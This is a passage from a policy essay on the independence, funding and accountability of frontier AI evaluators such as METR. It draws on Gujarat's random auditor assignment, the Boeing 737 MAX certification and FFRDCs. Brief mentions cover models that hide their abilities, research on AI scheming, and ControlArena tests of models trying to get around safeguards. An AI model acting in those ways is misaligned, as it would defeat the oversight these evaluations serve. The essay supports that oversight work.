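The remaining factories kept the old system, and engineers secretly checked some of their auditors' readings as well. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often made them up or adjusted them. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

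The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between factories). This reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a regulator with accurate figures.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

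### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

The behaviour of those firms shows the risk of choosing evaluators on reputation alone. METR's staff may be scrupulous, but relying on their scruples will work less well when a company can pick another evaluator. The White House accord lets each company pick its own auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would let it choose from a licensed list. Both arrangements are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

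Unlike in the old system, the companies pay METR no fee. But Anthropic can still decide whether to invite it back, and an invitation can matter as much as a fee to an evaluator that needs access. Replacing company money with donors' money therefore solves only part of the problem. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the evaluator.

A pool for frontier AI would be cheap. Suppose six companies each had two reviews a year, and each review cost $250,000, which is what METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic might cost. The 12 reviews would cost $3 million, and having another team repeat three of them would add $750,000. If the companies split the total equally, each would pay $625,000 a year. They would have no say over which evaluator received the money. METR would have to decide whether money from such a pool counted as funding from AI companies, since its rule is best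 at preventing the prospect of losing a particular customer.

The smoke-testing experiment is an imperfect guide to AI evaluation. A large gap between two engineers' measurements of the same chimney suggests cheating or carelessness, because competent engineers should get nearly the same number. But two competent teams could study Anthropic's safeguards and honestly disagree about whether the risk was low. If the pool paid evaluators more for agreeing with each other, they might learn to repeat the common view. Repeat checks would work best on narrower questions, such as how often a particular attack gets past a safeguard or how a model scores on a fixed set of tasks.

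Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, whereas only a few teams can assess a frontier company's safety claims, and some have worked with one developer for years. A random draw could replace METR with a team that knew nothing about Anthropic's monitoring systems. Random assignment would also require companies to share their secrets with more organisations. A sensible compromise might be to keep an evaluator for two or three years and then assign another at random, with some overlap so that the old team could brief the new one.

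The experiment can't show which of its changes mattered most. Independent payment, for example, might have done very little without the repeat checks. For a donor who can afford only one of the changes, repeat checks are probably the best choice, because they don't require the company to give up its right to choose its evaluator. A donor could pay for four to six of them with $1 million, at $160,000 to $250,000 each, and the first evaluator would know that someone might repeat its tests. The company would still have to give the second team access.

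The most serious limit on the analogy is that an American AI company can turn away an evaluator drawn at random. Gujarat's factories had to accept their auditors by law, and the regulator could shut them down. The EU AI Office comes closest to having the necessary power, since the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a company that refuses access. It could draw those experts at random from a qualified list and pay them itself, without a new law.

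If a government chooses the evaluator, an administration could also send a lenient one to a company it liked and a hostile one to a company it wanted to punish. Choosing by public lottery from a list with published entry rules would make this harder, though whoever wrote the rules could still keep unwelcome evaluators off the list. The American version would need particular care, because officials who already object to METR's ties could easily use them as an excuse to exclude it.

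## Accountability and state competence when testing is delegated

Even a fully independent evaluator can be wrong. Suppose METR judged a model's safeguards adequate and somebody then used the model to attack a hospital. METR would have to explain itself to its donors, and some of them might stop funding it. If UK AISI had made the same mistake, a minister would have to explain it to Parliament.

A minister who delegates part of a technical judgement to METR, a body outside government, still has a duty to explain it, because the minister chose to rely on METR. But delegating may leave the minister, and the MPs asking the questions, knowing much less about how METR reached its conclusion.

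### Who answers for a wrong finding

A government testing body answers to more people than an outside evaluator does, and some of them have legal rights to information.

| | Government testing body | METR, a nonprofit | Apollo, a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand an explanation | Ministers, legislators and public auditors | Its board and donors | Its board, investors and clients |
| What outsiders can get by law | Documents, with exemptions | Its annual tax return | Very little about its evaluations |
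| What it can lose | Its budget, its director or its powers | Donations, access and reputation | Clients, access and reputation |

A state attorney general can act against an American charity if its directors misuse its money, but not if one of its evaluations is poor. A client could sue Apollo for breaking a contract, but a patient in the hospital would have no contract with either of them.

Courts in the United States often cannot hold a government agency to a higher standard. In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board. The airline and the victims' families argued that federal inspectors had wrongly certified the plane. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the airline and the families could not sue, because the law protects the government's choices about how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work.

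A private body that does a government's checking may be more exposed to liability. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a flying association and its inspector owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a kit-built plane that the inspector had approved as fit to fly. The plane could not legally have flown without that approval. METR's reports have no such legal effect, so the case would be closely comparable only if a law made an evaluator's approval a condition of release. The FRONTIER Act comes close to doing that, but it would also shield its licensed verifiers from most lawsuits.

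That leaves politics as the main check on a public body's mistakes, and reputation as the main check on METR's. Reputation works quite well when other experts can examine the evidence, as they have with METR's time horizons, but badly when the evidence is secret. In 2026 a parliamentary committee tried to get secret evidence from a company, and an American nonprofit tried to get it from the White House.

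### A British committee asks for METR's evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. He asked for the full version of METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne would have accepted the missing material in another form. Byrne also asked for the basis for each redaction and set a deadline of December 4.

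Anthropic refused by letter on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The letter did not address each redaction. In it, Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

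Byrne wrote again the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from competitors did not justify keeping it from a committee that would not publish it.

This second request is harder to refuse because Anthropic has already shown the same material to METR, which had two security incidents this year. Anthropic can still say that a secret known to 11 MPs and their staff is likely to leak, and it may be right.

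The committee's legal power is limited in practice. Parliamentary committees can require people to produce documents. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists this power for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' own inquiries, and Byrne's committee also has it, though Byrne has so far only asked. The Commons last fined somebody in 1666, and most of Anthropic's executives and records are in the United States. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg turned down repeated invitations to appear before a Commons committee, though the same committee obtained some of Facebook's internal documents that year from an American businessman who had them with him on a visit to London.

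METR deserves some credit for making Byrne's question possible. If it had not secured the right to disclose the redactions, the committee might not have known that anything important was missing. Before METR's next review, a donor could ask it to negotiate a further right, to show the unredacted report in confidence to UK AISI or to a legislature that requests it. The company might refuse, but it would have to do so before anyone knew whether the findings were embarrassing.

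If Byrne does get the report, his committee will probably need UK AISI's help to understand it, since MPs are poorly placed to choose among the plausible interpretations of the missing evidence.

### How British ministers answer

Ministers are easier to question than Anthropic. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money, and had just taken a senior job at Anthropic. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked what the government had done about the conflict of interest and requested a reply within two weeks.

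Clifford resigned two days later. McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied on the last day and disclosed that officials had known about the job since July 31 and had agreed in August that Clifford could stay as chair if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. McDonald also set out the rules for his remaining weeks, including fortnightly reports to the department. This was much more than Byrne got from Anthropic, although McDonald left Onwurah's questions about AI safety to another minister.

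Other replies are less helpful. On November 30 the MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to American officials about Anthropic's decision to pause its next release, or about giving the US government power to halt AI development. The answer three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned a meeting of G7 foreign ministers and UK AISI's good relations with developers, but did not say whether either conversation had taken place.

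Still, the government has to reply to Parliament on a timetable that does not apply to companies. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that it normally has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its response to the business committee's report of November 18 is due in mid-January. UK AISI's staff can also expect to give evidence in person. They did so on October 13, alongside senior officials and after witnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee would have found it much harder to make the companies attend.

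### The White House withholds its testing framework

The American case shows how little these public duties can produce when a government doesn't want to share information. Around August 1, the White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but did not publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

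On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, and the framework's legal authority. It sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons: the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and neither Congress nor outside experts could check how.

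More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) found that they revealed very little of it. In October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), a question that matters a good deal to UK AISI.

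Protect Democracy had meanwhile narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce the key documents anyway. In a letter of October 30, they withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total.

The letter came with an index describing each record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

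- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its internal discussions.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May was the only record offered on the question of legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said that these names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

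Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. A judge can read the documents in private and order the government to release some of them, though judges usually defer to officials on national security.

Congress is the other route. Democrats were already pressing the White House about the framework in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects congressional oversight to increase after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, and it advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A committee with a new majority could subpoena the framework in January, but the White House could fight the subpoena for years.

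The government's index and METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss both show readers roughly what they are missing. But METR published its table because it had negotiated the right to do so, and nobody can sue Anthropic for redacting too much. Protect Democracy can at least argue in court that the exemptions do not apply.

Delegation could remove even that. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data from a federally funded diabetes study were not government records, because the researchers had kept the data and the agency had never obtained them. If CAISI paid METR to test models and received only a summary, a journalist might have no right to the rest. An agency that wants its testing to stay open to the public should require the underlying data in the contract, though it has a reason not to if it wants to avoid awkward requests.

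The administration has been more open about its accord with six AI companies. The two sides have set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline will get bad publicity and may anger the president, but it will face no legal penalty.

### What a contract cannot specify

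A government that buys evaluations has to describe what it wants. It can easily specify a number of tests and a deadline, but it would struggle to specify how hard the evaluators should try to get the best performance out of a model or how carefully they should read the results.

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), using prisons as their example. They assume that a service provider can put effort into two things the contract does not cover: cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and finding ways to improve quality.

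A contractor can cut costs without asking and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, it has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for either change and gets a smaller share of the benefit, because the government can carry on partly without that employee. The gains are:

- Cutting costs: s − x for the contractor, λ(s − h)/2 − x for the employee, and s − h − x for society.
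- Improving quality: q/2 − y for the contractor, λq/2 − y for the employee, and q − y for society.

Here s is the saving, h is the harm to quality, and q is the value of the improvement. Developing the saving costs x, and developing the improvement costs y. The employee's share depends on λ, which is 1 if the government could not use the idea at all without the employee and 0 if it could easily use the idea alone.

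Suppose a testing contractor could spend $40,000 on software that reads test transcripts automatically and saves $70,000 in staff time. The software misses strange behaviour that a person would have noticed, which costs the government $65,000. The contractor gains $30,000 by building it, but society loses $35,000 overall. The contractor could also spend $10,000 on a better way to catch models that hide their abilities, worth $30,000 to the government. It receives half of that value, $15,000, so it makes this investment too, and society gains $20,000.

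If λ is one half, a public employee does neither, because the effort exceeds the personal reward in both cases. Society is then $15,000 better off with the employee. But if the software did less than $50,000 of harm, the contractor would be better, because its improvement would outweigh its corner-cutting.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny favour public provision where cost-cutting can do serious damage that a contract cannot prevent, and private provision where innovation matters more. They thought the case against private contractors was fairly strong for maximum-security prisons, because it is hard to write a contract that stops guards from using too much force. Both considerations apply to AI evaluation, since a careless reading of transcripts could miss a dangerous ability, but the methods are so immature that innovation matters a great deal.

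The contractor in the model wants profit. In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a nonprofit has less reason to cut corners because its owners cannot keep the savings as profit. This favours METR over Apollo for work whose quality is hard to describe, although METR's staff might still cut corners to finish sooner or take on another project. Because METR receives donations, it also does not have to cut costs to make money on a government contract.

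The model also assumes, generously to governments, that officials can see how good the work is, even if they could not prove it in court. If officials can't tell that the new method for catching hidden abilities is any better, they will not pay extra for it. The contractor then has no reason to develop it and only builds the software. In the example, this raises society's loss from $15,000 to $35,000.

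### The intelligent customer

An intelligent customer is a buyer who can tell good work from bad. Nuclear regulators apply the idea to power station operators, which hire contractors for much of their engineering but remain responsible for safety. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects each operator to keep enough in-house expertise to supervise its contractors.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, a regulator may buy expert advice, but doing so does not relieve it of its responsibilities.

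For AI, a reasonable standard is that officials could rerun a tenth of an evaluator's tests and explain any difference in the results. They would need engineers, computing power and access to the model, but far less of each than doing all the testing would require. Officials who could only check that the report arrived on time and covered the agreed topics would not meet this standard.

People lose this skill if they never use it. An engineer who joins a ministry to supervise contracts will know less about current models after two years, and may leave for a job with more engineering. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee seems to have had this in mind when it said that Britain must constantly refresh its capabilities as well as retain them. So even a government that buys most of its evaluations should probably have its own staff run some.

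### Boeing's delegates and the 737 MAX

The best-known case of a regulator delegating too much comes from American aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because it relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees approve much of the aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing chose these delegates and paid their salaries. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of roughly 1,500 people who did this work.

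Official reviews found problems on both sides:

- An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved with MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that described the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it. Key certification engineers told investigators that they did not.
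- The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 described delegates with conflicting loyalties. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA. A month earlier, Congress had changed the rules so that the FAA must approve Boeing's individual delegates and Boeing can be fined for interfering with their work.

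The FAA could not easily have taken the work back. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that doing so would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, or about $180,000 per employee. The estimate covered the whole American industry, and Elwell was defending delegation, so he had no reason to keep it low. But hiring even half that many people would have been an enormous task for an agency that had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades.

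METR's staff are very different from Boeing's delegates because Anthropic does not employ them or decide their promotions. A developer's own safety team is closer to those delegates, and a government that accepted the team's test results as its own would almost exactly repeat the FAA's arrangement. The internal controls in the White House accord come close to this, although the accord adds an outside auditor.

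The inspector general found that the FAA had information about MCAS that did not reach the engineers who needed it. The finding also applies when outside evaluators do the testing. If METR tests a model in May and the developer changes it in June, officials need someone who will ask whether the May results still hold.

Elwell's estimate is also a reason to keep some public testing while it is still cheap. METR's whole staff would cost roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, less than 1% of what the FAA would have needed. If METR closed today, Britain or the United States could afford to build a team of that size. They may not be able to afford a replacement if governments spend ten years relying on a large private industry.

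### Research centres that serve the government

The United States has a more successful way to use outside experts. Since the Second World War, federal agencies have sponsored research centres that do long-term technical work which neither civil servants nor ordinary contractors could do as well. There are about 40 of these federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), run by universities, nonprofits and some companies. The nonprofits RAND and MITRE each operate several.

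An agency can sponsor one of these centres for up to five years at a time and renew the agreement after a review, and many centres have lasted for decades. The centre may see sensitive government information and other companies' trade secrets. In return for this stability and access, it must be free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to the agency, and stay out of ordinary competition for federal contracts.

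The founding of the Aerospace Corporation shows why rules about conflicts of interest exist. In the 1950s the US Air Force relied on a company for advice about its missile programme while that company's parent wanted to sell it hardware. Rival manufacturers and members of Congress objected, and in 1960 the Air Force helped set up Aerospace as a nonprofit that would give advice but not manufacture. Apollo would have trouble meeting the same standard because it sells both evaluations and monitoring tools.

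These centres can also weaken the agencies that depend on them. In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, budget director David Bell warned that contracting had drawn capable people out of government, partly because contractors paid more. He wanted public officials to keep deciding what research to do and whether it was any good, and he recommended better pay so that agencies could hire people able to make those decisions. Congress later went further by limiting how much work the Defense Department could buy from its centres each year.

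METR resembles an FFRDC in that it is a nonprofit, refuses money from the companies it studies, and has access to their confidential information. But no agency sponsors it, reviews it every five years, or guarantees its income. It can also choose its own questions, which an FFRDC mostly cannot.

NIST, which houses CAISI, already has a federally funded research and development centre for cybersecurity, which MITRE has run since 2014. An AI evaluation centre on the same model could give CAISI a permanent team of outside specialists without going through federal hiring for each one. The centre would cost public money, which CAISI is short of. A donor could pay for the legal and technical design, but an agency would have to want the centre and Congress would have to fund it. Under the present administration, a centre that answered to its sponsoring agency would face the same pressure to keep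 quiet as CAISI.

### France merges its experts with its regulator

France went in the opposite direction. Its nuclear safety authority, the ASN, used to make decisions with technical advice from a separate public institute, the IRSN, which had about three times as many staff. On January 1, 2025, the two merged into a single body, the ASNR.

The French government planned to build new reactors and wanted faster decisions, so it proposed merging the nuclear regulator with the IRSN, the institute that gave it technical advice. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023 and approved it a year later. Staff unions and other critics feared that the experts would lose their independence. The IRSN had published its advice, so anybody could see when the regulator departed from it. To preserve some of this independence and openness, the new law requires the merged body, the ASNR, to separate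 the people who assess a file from those who prepare the decision, and to publish the experts' findings.

The merger shows that a country with decades of experience can choose to put its experts and its regulator in one organization, and that doing so reduces public scrutiny. It is too recent to show whether decisions have become faster or safer.

France's case is closer to a choice that Britain may face than to the use of METR, because the IRSN was already a publicly funded state body. If Parliament creates an AI regulator, UK AISI could become part of it or remain a separate adviser. A merged body would have the institute's engineers on staff when it used its powers. If UK AISI stayed separate and was free to publish its advice, the public could learn when its engineers had warned against a decision. METR could also publish warnings if the institute stopped doing so, but only about the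 models that companies let it examine.

### How outside work can build public skill

Buying technical work can erode a government's own skill, depending on whether officials take part in the work or only receive a report. Several AI projects have involved officials in ways that a donor could support.

#### Joint work

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, began with few engineers. In September 2023 it announced a partnership with ARC Evals, now METR, to assess risks before that autumn's AI summit. The Taskforce could have hired more engineers without METR's help, but the partnership gave it access to people who had already tested frontier models.

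The exchange soon went both ways. In 2024 Apollo worked with researchers from UK AISI, METR and other groups on *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming*, which describes how a developer could argue that a model was not secretly pursuing its own aims. UK AISI also worked with Redwood Research on ControlArena, software for testing whether safeguards hold against a model that tries to get around them. Officials who help write such software know its weaknesses, which would be hard to learn from a finished report.

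#### Open tools

UK AISI's free framework, Inspect, now has users at several other national institutes and at independent evaluators, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An official who knows Inspect can rerun an outside evaluator's test without learning a new system, and an engineer who moves between METR and a government can start work sooner. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help, and those with small budgets benefit most from not having to write their own software.

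Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to make Inspect the industry standard, which they say would need sustained government support. They also warn against stretching UK AISI's technical staff too thin. A donor could pay outside engineers to write documentation, fix faults and train officials in smaller countries, so that UK AISI's staff don't have to.

#### People who move

Staff who join a government bring knowledge that no report contains. Paul Christiano's move to the US AI Safety Institute is the clearest example, and UK AISI also gained such knowledge from the academics it hired. Secondments provide the same benefit for a year or two, and if the person returns to METR, METR gains somebody who knows what officials need.

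People also leave. Matt Clifford, for example, had been the prime minister's AI adviser before joining Anthropic. If a seconded expert leaves and nobody has been trained to take over, the secondment may add nothing lasting. The host agency could prevent this by pairing each visitor with a permanent official who runs the tests for the last few months.

A donor who funds an evaluation for a government can attach similar conditions. The evaluator would hand over its code and data, an official would work on the project from the start, and the government would rerun part of the test a year later without help. These conditions would make the evaluation slower and somewhat more expensive. If a $250,000 review took 15% more staff time, the extra cost would be about $37,500, much less than commissioning the review again because nobody in the ministry knew how to repeat it.
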